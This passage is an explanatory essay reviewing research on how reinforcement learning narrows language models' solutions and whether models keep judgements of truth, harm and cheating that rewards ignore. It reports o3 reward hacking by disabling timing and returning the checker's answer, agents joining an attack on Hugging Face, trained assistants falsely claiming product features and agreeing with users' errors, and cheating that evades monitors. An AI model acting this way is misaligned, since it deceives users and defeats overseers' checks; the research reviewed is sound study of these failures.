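ProRL matters most here because its developers designed it to answer the objection that RLVR adds nothing. It trains for much longer than usual and periodically resets the reference policy in its KL penalty. Its developers argue that the disappointing results come from subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a lot elsewhere. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, which partly supports their argument. In three kinds of puzzle, ProRL still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested, and 39 of version 2's 48 gains were outside maths.

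On other puzzles, much of the improvement is in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the base model 40%.

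Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by other, stronger models. For questions that ProRL had lost, these solutions became less probable. In one comparison, the probability of an average token fell by about 11%. Compounded over 100 tokens, that drop makes the exact text about 90,000 times less likely. A solution can therefore become too unlikely to appear in practice without any single token becoming very improbable.

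### What a falling pass@k leaves open

A falling average doesn't show that a model has gained nothing, since new successes may be hidden by a larger number of losses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, make this objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts and its true success rate is one in eight, its pass@256 is already

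$$1-(7/8)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4\times10^{-15}.$$

Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still shifts probability from other solutions to the favoured ones. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining. It can worsen the model's performance on other problems because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for twenty passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64.3% of the training effort went to problems that the model solved in at least seven of its eight attempts.

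Yuan and colleagues then restricted updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. They used rewards of 1 and −1 without GRPO's comparison with the group, so these failures still produced updates. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. When they trained instead on problems with more successes, pass@256 fell, and it fell further as the number of successes increased. Because the reward for a correct answer was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the choice of training problems causes much of the narrowing.

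The saturation calculation is a little too strong, because one success in eight attempts doesn't show that the true success rate is near one in eight. If the model solves a problem on average once in 500 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in any group of eight, and its pass@256 on that problem is only about 40%. If a training set contains many such problems, some updates on problems with one observed success could still extend the range of problems the model solves.

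### Where Countdown solutions are lost

Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem, not how many ways it can solve it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured the number of ways with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as $4\times7-9+5$ or $4\times9-7-5$. The puzzles are small enough for a program to list every valid solution, counting those that differ only in the order of a sum or product as one.

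The researchers define a model's *coverage* as the share of these solutions that it finds in 320 attempts. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles:

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
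| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275, while pass@1 rose to between five and six times its step-50 value. The paper's claim of a more than fiftyfold rise fits a comparison with step 25. In 320 attempts per puzzle, the model produced an average of about 16 correct answers at step 50, covering a third of the solutions, and about 91 at step 275, covering a ninth.

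But coverage fell from a peak in the middle of training. The base model's coverage was only 0.097, slightly below the final value, largely because fewer than 3% of its outputs had a valid format. Early training led the model to produce solutions that the base model rarely produced, and later training made many of them rare again. These figures don't show how many solutions the base model would have found if its outputs had been in a valid format.

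Coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. The model solved another 33 puzzles at step 50 but none of them at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

Zhou and Li then asked whether the late model no longer starts on the missing solutions or can't finish them. They group solutions into *families* by the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and write the chance of solving a puzzle through a family $b$ as

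$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{start with } b)\times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid \text{start with } b).$$

The first factor is access and the second is execution.

In one test, training changed the probability of a solution's opening far more than that of the arithmetic that followed. The test measured the probability the model assigned to each token of 1,530 valid solutions at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the average log-probability of tokens before the first operation fell by 4.50, which makes a token about 90 times less likely. For the tokens that followed, it fell by only 0.28, a factor of about 1.3. In a separate GRPO run, the corresponding falls were 8.08 and 0.71.

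In another test, the researchers supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and left the rest to the model. At step 275, the opening raised the share of attempts that reached a valid solution in the chosen family from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some of the increase is automatic, because a model given the first step of a family will finish in that family more often than one free to start anywhere. The baseline was also unusually low. With the test's neutral introduction and no opening, the model reached a valid solution of any kind only 6% of the time, compared with its usual 28.5%.

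The comparison over time is more informative because it keeps the opening fixed. The model's success rate from the supplied openings rose from 0.113 at step 50 to 0.212 at step 275, so it had become better at finishing families that it was less likely to start.

Zhou and Li also examined 28 families that the model found at step 50 but never in 320 free attempts at step 275. Given the opening, the later model completed them 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the earlier one. That difference is within the margin of error, but the later model had clearly not lost the ability. Even on the 33 lost puzzles, inserting a suitable opening into one of the model's own failed attempts led to a valid solution in the chosen family 17.6% of the time, compared with a reference rate of 4.4% calculated by counting the possible ways to continue.

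For Countdown, this is strong evidence that a model can still carry out a solution after that solution disappears from its samples. It is weaker evidence that the model can still evaluate the solution, because a model can finish a solution without estimating how likely it is to work. The late model might be able to complete "4 ×" without representing anywhere that "4 ×" is a good way to start.

### How far the Countdown result carries

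Longer problems give a model more chances to go wrong after a good start. Zhou and Li gave RLVR-trained models first calculations that their base models had found for ordinary maths problems but that the trained models had stopped using. The trained models then finished correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, a harder set. They could therefore still use many of the neglected approaches, although mistakes in later steps also limited their success.

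One of the GSM8K problems asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many he has left this year. The base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After RLVR, it never did so in 64 attempts and usually wrote an equation instead. Its pass@64 was already perfect before training, so that score didn't reflect the change.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for eight problems at the edge of a model's ability, which both the base model and its trained version failed in all 16 attempts. The base model gave two correct answers in 128 attempts when made to begin with "Alright", and three when made to begin with "Alright, I". However, the researchers had selected these problems because another method solved them, so they are an unusual sample. A conversational opening also helps a model much less than the first step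 of a particular solution, so the result doesn't contradict the Countdown study, though it does show that changing the first words isn't enough in general.

The narrowing also depends on what training precedes or replaces RLVR. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model without reward on several listed solutions to each Countdown puzzle. Its coverage was 0.709 and its pass@1 was 0.333, compared with 0.268 and 0.429 for the late GRPO model. Training on eight solutions per puzzle instead of one raised coverage from 0.471 to 0.766. The OLMo 3 series goes through supervised training and preference training before RLVR. Its accuracy rose at each stage, with little loss of variety in the first calculation.

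Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained the same base model on the same maths dataset in two ways. Supervised training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four. On Minerva, RLVR solved 40.8% of questions with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for supervised training, but only 55.2% within 256 attempts, compared with 66.9%. Worked solutions contain information that a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't, so the two methods didn't receive equal amounts of evidence.

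### Why one continuation takes over

The drift towards common answers also happens at each token. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, trace it to the same self-reinforcement as in the earlier three-move example. Successes mostly strengthen the token the model already chooses most often, and that token also gains the most probability when an unlikely one is penalised. Penalising the leading token shifts probability back to the others.

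If $K$ attempts reach the same point, the expected number of different next tokens is

$$\sum_v \left[1-(1-p_v)^K\right],$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. With eight attempts and three tokens at 60%, 30% and 10%, this comes to about 2.5. At 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, it is about 1.2. Once one token dominates at a point where solutions diverge, more attempts mostly repeat the same approach.

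Peng and colleagues changed the training updates to preserve alternatives. After a correct answer, their method shares some of the reinforcement among the few most likely tokens. After a wrong answer, it penalises the most likely token more heavily. It makes both changes only where the model is relatively uncertain.

In a toy problem with six correct three-letter sequences, a model trained with GRPO ended up producing only one of them. Adding a general reward for randomness preserved all six but cut accuracy to 48%, because probability also spread to sequences that earned nothing. The new method kept all six with 100% accuracy. On maths benchmarks, it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 by 17.6% and pass@256 by 4.1% over the base model. The checker gave correct answers the same reward in both methods, so the reward alone can't explain why GRPO lost correct solutions.

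A different reward can make the collapse much worse. Some methods have no answer key and reward whichever answer most of the model's own attempts agree on. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that such training often improved accuracy at first and then ruined it. Eventually the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems, which earned full reward because every attempt agreed. Training remained stable when the researchers stopped the updates from directly changing the answer tokens but still used agreement to score the reasoning.

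### How the starting model can decide the result

Training can also move a model away from a better solution because the model can't yet complete it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves this for a very small problem. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but accepts "2, 2" only after a prompt of 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time.

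Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step, whatever came before. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability $p$. If its first digit is 2, it needs a prompt of 1 and another 2, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio of the two success rates is

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1-p}.$$

Starting with 1 succeeds more often than starting with 2 only if $p$ is above one third. With $p = 0.4$, it succeeds a third more often, so training reinforces it. With $p = 0.3$, it succeeds less often, so training moves towards starting with 2. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, the final success rate approaches 1 when $p = 0.4$ and ½ when $p = 0.3$.

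As with the weak chess program's queen sacrifice, the low score is accurate for the current policy, but training on it makes the better policy harder to reach. More samples per update wouldn't help. The proof assumes that the model learns only from successful attempts and is trained without a KL penalty. Under its conditions, one solution earns more reward overall, but training still ends at another.

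The same theory also identifies cases where RLVR works well. If each correct step makes a correct final answer sufficiently more likely, the number of updates needed grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. It can grow exponentially when partial progress gives almost no advantage. Ordinary maths is probably closer to the first case, since a partly correct solution often helps a model reach the answer, but Barzilai and colleagues didn't measure this in real models.

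### Learning from problems with no initial success

Reward training has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a base model never sampled a correct path through a graph. Four training methods all ended with a success rate of zero. Two of them estimated the value of partial solutions by sampling continuations, but every continuation failed, so the estimates were useless. Training these two for about five times longer made no difference.

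Most observed success rates of zero don't mean that the model can never solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time still has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and later success wouldn't show that it had learned anything new. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) used a stricter filter and found 147 problems, out of 2,000, that a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed in all 64 attempts. During ordinary GRPO training on the full set, average pass@8 on these 147 problems rose to about 24% and then stopped improving. More than 75% of them still had no successes after 1,200 updates.

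So reward training taught the model to solve some of these problems, though not most of them. The model's pass@1 also rose from 0.6% to 23.9% on 22 similar problems outside the training set. That gain is real, but its size is uncertain because there were so few problems.

Hints made many of the 147 problems accessible:

| Share of a stronger model's solution shown | pass@8 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
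| One quarter | 34.0% |
| One half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Zhu and Han trained the model on 128 of these problems, starting with the whole solution as a possible hint. Whenever the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts with a shorter hint, the method ruled out longer ones for that problem. This continued until the model could often work without help. Its average score across nine benchmarks reached 47.3%, compared with 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. The method also improved pass@k on the AIME competitions at every $k$ up to 256. Because the hints gave the model solution steps it would almost never have produced itself, the method compensates for poor exploration, and these gains don't show that the model explored adequately on its own.

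A model may also fail a problem because its answer reaches the length limit. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that one large model never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, with no change to the model itself. Some of what RLVR seems to teach a model may therefore be how to finish within the limit.

Training can change which problems a model solves while barely changing how many it solves. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, repeatedly trained a model on the same 1,024 problems and gave it 64 attempts at each. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from no success to at least one, and 116 went from at least one success to none. The model tended to be more uncertain near the start of failed attempts at problems it later solved. This fits the Countdown result, since a model that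 still varies how it begins has more chances to find a beginning that works.

Zhu and colleagues used this pattern in a method called NAPO. When every attempt in a group fails, it gives larger penalties to those with more uncertainty near the start, where the policy should be easier to redirect. These are the results at pass@256:

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
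| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

Each AIME competition has 30 problems, so GRPO solved two more than the base model in 2025 and one fewer in 2024. NAPO did better on both, but neither method matched the base model on Math-Beyond, a benchmark meant to test whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities. The table does not clearly support a general rule that RLVR either expands or narrows what a model can solve.

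### Is the internal geometry rebuilt or mostly kept?

In the geometric terms used earlier, training could make a solution rare by bringing the points for different situations together, so that later parts of the network couldn't distinguish them. It could also leave the points roughly where they were and change only the readout that chooses the next token. A sample of answers might look the same in either case.

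The Countdown results fit the second possibility better. Once it had the first number and operation, the late model could finish a family of solutions as often as before, which it shouldn't be able to do if it had lost the distinctions needed for that family. The probabilities of later tokens also changed little, which suggests that training left much of the relevant computation intact.

Zhou and Li also mixed the weights of the late model with those from step 50, only in layers 20 to 28. On 100 puzzles, coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, and pass@1 rose from 0.278 to 0.305, which is within the margin of error. Asking the late model to use a different method had almost no effect. An average of two very differently organised networks would be unlikely to work this well, so training probably hadn't rebuilt those layers. But the model used more openings at step 50, and some of the recovered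 solutions may depend on information that only the earlier weights held.

Barzilai and colleagues assume a mostly fixed geometry in their theory. Their model has a set of skills from earlier training, and RLVR changes only how often it selects each one. They motivate this with a standard approximation for small weight changes, in which a network's features stay fixed and training learns a new weighted sum of them. The approximation is plausible for short training with small updates, but their theorem assumes it and so can't be evidence for it.

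Counting how many weights changed wouldn't show whether RLVR erased the other solutions either, because a small change to a few weights could remove the network's distinction between two important situations, while a large change to many weights could preserve it. A better test would compare the network's activity on the same neglected solutions before and after RLVR. Researchers could then check whether a probe still recovers the differences between those solutions, and whether changing those differences still affects the answer.

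## Whether language models still judge by standards their reward did not score

When a maths model drops one of two correct methods, its reward never counted against that method. Critics of the strong claim face a harder case when the reward does not score a standard or works against it. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant on the ratings customers give straight after a conversation. A customer wants a phone with 5G, and the cheapest phone lacks it. If the assistant claims the phone has 5G, the customer leaves happy and gives a high rating. The ratings do not score truth, and in this case training favours the false answer.

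A reward that consistently opposes a standard, such as truth, is more likely to teach a network to track that standard than a reward that ignores it. If customers rewarded only false claims, the assistant would have to distinguish true claims from false ones to pick the false ones. If they liked every glowing claim, it could earn top ratings without making that distinction. Approval ratings are closer to the second case, because people tend to like good news whether or not it is true.

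### Standards learned from text

An agent trained from scratch has few sources of standards besides its reward. The program that steered a boat in circles in a lagoon to score points couldn't have judged that this was cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play.

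During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes marked exams, corrections, safety warnings and arguments about cheating. A model that distinguishes true statements from false ones can better predict how a correction will continue. Pretraining therefore tends to teach a model many standards before anyone chooses a reward.

In the geometric terms used earlier, pretraining can leave a difference $d$ between the points for a true claim and a false one, and approval training can change how the output depends on $d$ without making $d$ zero.

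### What an assistant claims and what it answers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shop much like the one above. They tested two language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 3,600 scenarios, the assistant helped a customer choose among three products. Its private product information showed that the cheapest one had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the feature out. Another language model then classified the assistant's claims. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

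| Product information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Denied the feature, before | Denied the feature, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Doesn't mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Training made the assistant much less truthful, but its claims still depended partly on the facts. It claimed the feature for 97.8% of the products that had it and 67.9% of those that lacked it. If its claims no longer depended on the facts, the two figures would be about the same.

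Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models had become confused about the products or had merely stopped reporting what they could work out. They asked each model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of its answer as its "belief", $p$. They compared this with the claim $y$ that it made to the customer, which is 1 if it claimed the feature and 0 if it denied it. Their index of indifference to truth is

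$$BI = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives half the products a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. If it claims the feature only for the first half, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the feature for nine products in ten in both halves, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. A model that claimed the feature only for the second half would have an $r$ of −1, so its index would also be 0. Its claims would be false but would depend closely on its beliefs.

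The index rose by 0.285 after training. Either worse claims or worse multiple-choice answers could have caused the rise, and the index alone can't distinguish between them. Liang and colleagues think the change was mainly in the claims, because after training the models asserted features much more often even when their multiple-choice answers gave those features a low probability.

This evidence comes from the models' answers, not from a probe of the network's activity. The test is also easy when the product information includes the feature, because the model only has to look it up. Approval training clearly didn't stop the models from reading a product sheet, but that is weaker evidence about how they handle truths they would have to recall or work out.

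The trained models also paltered more, meaning they misled with true statements. A model might do this by judging which facts would put the customer off and leaving them out, or by just repeating the attractive lines of the product sheet, which requires no such judgement.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth, makes the question easier to study inside a network. Suppose a network computes a signal $t$, which is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. If the user has endorsed the claim, the network agrees with probability

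$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2t+b)}},$$

where $b$ is the pull of the user's opinion. With $b = 1$, the network agrees with a false claim 27% of the time. If approval training raises $b$ to 3, it agrees 73% of the time, although $t$ is the same as before. Another network might keep $b = 1$ but stop computing $t$ whenever the user gives an opinion. With $t = 0$, it also agrees 73% of the time. The first network still registers the mistake and the second doesn't, but their answers to false claims look identical.

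In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that attacked KataGo, found evidence for something like the second network. They gave seven models of roughly seven billion parameters multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

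The researchers then applied the output stage to the activity after each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues had done with the chess program Leela. When the user gave no opinion, Llama 3.1 8B came to favour the correct answer in its middle and later layers. When the user gave a wrong opinion, it shifted towards the user's answer at about the same depth and never strongly favoured the correct one.

They also replaced the activity in Llama's last layer with activity from the same question without the opinion, which cut Llama's agreement by 36%. The reverse swap made it agree with the wrong answer 47% of the time. This is weaker causal evidence than it sounds, because the network has nearly settled on its answer by the last layer. The swap therefore mostly exchanges one answer for another and can't show how the opinion changed the answer.

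Approval training can't be the whole cause of this behaviour either. The seven models included OPT and Pythia, which had learned only to predict text. Such a model may repeat an answer because answers often recur in ordinary text.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the first kind of network. He studied twelve models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, he made two rankings of the *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The first ranked heads by how much their output changed when a user's answer to a trivia question was wrong rather than right. The second ranked them by how much their output changed when a statement with no user's opinion attached was false rather than true. If a network checks users' claims with the same components it uses for isolated statements, many of the same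 heads should be near the top of both rankings.

In the small model Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were shared. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma, its agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Deleting $t$ from the example network with $b = 1$ would have a similar effect on agreement.

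This is good evidence that a signal about the error normally restrains agreement, but it doesn't fully support the title's claim. Silencing the heads shows that they mattered when Gemma had resisted the user. In the 28% of cases where it had already agreed, the signal may have been present but too weak, or absent. And if Gemma can still judge isolated statements without these heads, it must have another way of doing so.

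The same check is uninformative for another of the models, Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy was 50% both before and after silencing, no better than guessing between true and false.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues looked for a preference for the correct answer, but a network can register that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without favouring Canberra. Their method also reads only what the output stage would choose from each layer, so it would miss a signal in a direction that the output stage doesn't use, while a probe could find it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier findings conflict and that most of the research covers questions with a known right answer.

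Models seem to process opinions differently from facts. Pandey found that agreement on contested claims used some of the same heads, but the heads' output pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to the one for factual claims. The factual signal therefore isn't a general marker of things a model would dispute. Its existence also gives little reason to expect an equally clear signal for whether a political argument is fair or a poem is good.

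### Whether the signal survives more training

Pandey compared models before and after several kinds of further training:

| Further training | Agreement with false claims | Measure of the shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to 3.3, 70B | Fell from 39% to 3.5% | Shared heads fell from 57 to 51 of the top 72 |
| DPO against sycophancy, Mistral 7B | Fell by 93% | Probe accuracy almost unchanged |
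| DPO against sycophancy, Gemma-2-2B | Fell by 46% | Probe accuracy almost unchanged |
| DPO that turned Mistral 7B into Zephyr | Rose 3.6-fold | Correlation between head rankings went from 0.846 to 0.848 |

The first three rows are a poor test of the strong claim because that training discouraged agreement with false claims, and so favored detecting them. The Zephyr row is much more relevant because training on preferences made the model more sycophantic. Even so, the heads that responded to a user's error still closely matched those that responded to a false statement. But this result comes from a single pair of models, and a similar ranking of heads doesn't show that their signal remained equally accurate.

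The probes were far from perfect to begin with. Pandey derived each one from users' right and wrong answers and used it to tell true statements from false ones. Given one true and one false statement, the probes ranked them correctly 83% to 85% of the time in three models, but only 61% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The overlap also exists without approval training. In an untuned version of that smallest model, seven of the top 15 heads appeared in both rankings; chance would produce fewer than one. That fits the idea that pretraining supplies the distinction and later training changes how much it affects the answer.

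### Harmful requests and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so their reward partly covers harmfulness. But the reward scores only the response, so a network could learn which requests to refuse without separately representing harm. Training it to comply would then remove its only judgement of harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such a representation in three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They recorded the network's activity at two points, the end of the user's request and the end of the fixed formatting text that follows it. They averaged the activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. Then they checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to, using

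$$s(h) = \cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The cosine measures how closely two directions match, so a positive score means the model's activity is more like its activity for harmful requests than for harmless ones. At the end of the request, the score usually matched whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the formatting text, the activity instead reflected whether the model would refuse.

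The evidence so far comes only from a kind of probe, but the researchers also changed the models' activity. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. One harmless request was "how to kill the lights in my room?" The models began to answer "Certainly" when the researchers pushed the activity in the harmfulness direction, but the answer generally stayed "No" when they pushed it in the refusal direction. A direction that merely triggered refusals couldn't make the models answer "Certainly", because that is the opposite of a refusal.

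Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the examples, but the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed. This is close to the case the strong claim needs, because the new training worked directly against the standard. But the training was short and narrow, and it used examples to imitate instead of a reward. Longer training could have a different effect.

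The harmfulness score is unreliable for individual requests. Among harmful requests that the models had accepted, it detected 93.9% in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen 2, where random guessing would detect half. Persuasive rewording could also change the score. Among reworded requests that got past Llama 2's refusals, it detected only 41.6%. For many of the requests it missed, the network's activity at the end of the request looked more like its activity for harmless ones, so the model had failed to judge the request harmful as well as failing to refuse it.

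### What models answer about their own cheating

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by means the task's designers didn't intend. METR found many examples when it tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and a checker would compare the program's output with a known correct answer. The program disabled part of the timing system, found the answer the checker had already calculated, and returned it.

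METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes" after cheating. On one task, METR also told o3 to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, with 20 attempts for each wording. These instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts.

The score didn't distinguish the intended solution from the shortcut, so the intended solution was a standard outside the score. METR notes that o3 received no reward during these tests, so its behaviour reflects habits from earlier training. METR's report doesn't establish exactly what that training rewarded, but METR thinks cheating had probably earned reward in similar tasks.

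In July 2026, OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they did so despite recognising in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

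### Whether these verdicts are only learned phrases

Developers train language models on a great deal of text that condemns cheating, and also train them to describe themselves as honest. A model might therefore answer "no" to any question about whether its conduct was proper. Ten identical answers about one plan don't rule this out, because they cover only one case.

Harding and Sharadin's test for "trying" suggests a better experiment. A researcher could show the model pairs of solutions to the same task, one honest and one that exploits the checker, and ask the same question about each. If the model is judging the solutions, its answer should change when the exploit appears but not when someone renames the variables. o3's answers on other tasks are some evidence that it doesn't always say "no". But those plans were also cheating by METR's standard, so the "yes" answers could be mistakes,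 or o3 could have treated finding a loophole as part of the challenge.

The work on harmfulness answers this objection better. Zhao and colleagues predicted that one change to the network's activity would turn "No" into "Certainly" and that another generally wouldn't, and both predictions held. A model repeating a stock phrase wouldn't respond so selectively. The models might still have learned the concept entirely from text, as most people learn that a chemical is poisonous, but the claim depends on whether the network can apply the distinction to a new case.

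### Judging without acting on the judgement

A more serious objection is that o3's verdict didn't guide its choice. A defender of the strong claim could say that a judgement which appears only on request isn't the system's own evaluation of the move. Harding's criteria partly support this, because they require the system to use the information to perform the task. If o3 used the distinction to answer METR's question but not to write the program, it represented the distinction for the first task but perhaps not for the second.

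But a model can judge a move by an outside standard without acting on that judgement. A coding model trained to maximise its score would choose the exploit even if it accurately represented that the user wouldn't want it.

Asking a model to reason first doesn't reliably bring any judgement it has suppressed to bear on its answer. When Liang and colleagues told several models to reason before advising a customer or client, paltering and empty rhetoric consistently increased. In GPT-4o-mini, paltering rose by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%.

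In other cases the judgement does affect what a model does. Silencing the shared heads made Gemma agree with many more false claims, so the signal in those heads had been reducing its agreement. Pushing activity in the harmfulness direction also made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests. These interventions show that the signals can influence a model's choices, but not that they will determine those choices when a strong reward favours something else.

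### Would heavier reward training erase the judgement?

Even if pretraining supplied these standards, a long enough run of reward training might remove them. The T-maze agents stopped tracking a signal once their routine made it unnecessary, and the same could in principle happen to a language model.

Disuse alone would probably be slow to weaken a model's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Many training methods shrink every weight a little at each update. With a learning rate of one in a million and a shrinkage coefficient of 0.1, each update multiplies an unused weight by $1-10^{-7}$, so after 10,000 updates the weight would still have 99.9% of its original size. Interference is a greater danger, because the weights used to tell true claims from false ones also have other uses, and updates made for those uses could change them.

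An opinion piece in Social Europe makes a broad version of this argument, suggesting that training a whole model to score well on one narrow measure after another may distort its performance elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. It presents this as a suspicion and gives no measurements. The symptoms it lists, such as sycophancy and overconfident wrong answers, could also appear in a model whose internal judgement was intact.

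There is better evidence that reward training can ruin a model's answers. Ye and colleagues' models, for example, collapsed into giving the same answer to many different problems. A model in that state no longer judges answers in its ordinary output, but the collapse alone doesn't show whether its earlier layers still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, or whether a little retraining would have restored its judgment.

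Of the language models discussed here, o3 comes closest to testing the effect of heavy reward training, since reinforcement learning was a large part of how OpenAI made it. Its ten "no" answers show that at least one judgement by a standard its reward did not score survived or developed during that training. Without an earlier version's answers to the same questions, though, nobody can tell whether training damaged the judgement behind o3's "yes" answers on other tasks.

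To test this directly, researchers could save copies of a model throughout a long training run in which false claims or exploits earned more reward. They could ask each copy to judge matched honest and dishonest answers, fit a probe to its internal activity, and check whether changing that activity still changed its verdicts. If the probe and the verdicts both got worse while the model remained competent at its task, that would be strong evidence that the reward had damaged the judgement itself.

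In such a run, the model's verdicts alone would be poor evidence of whether it can still recognise cheating. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Training could similarly change the model's answers about cheating, even if its network still distinguished an exploit from an honest solution.
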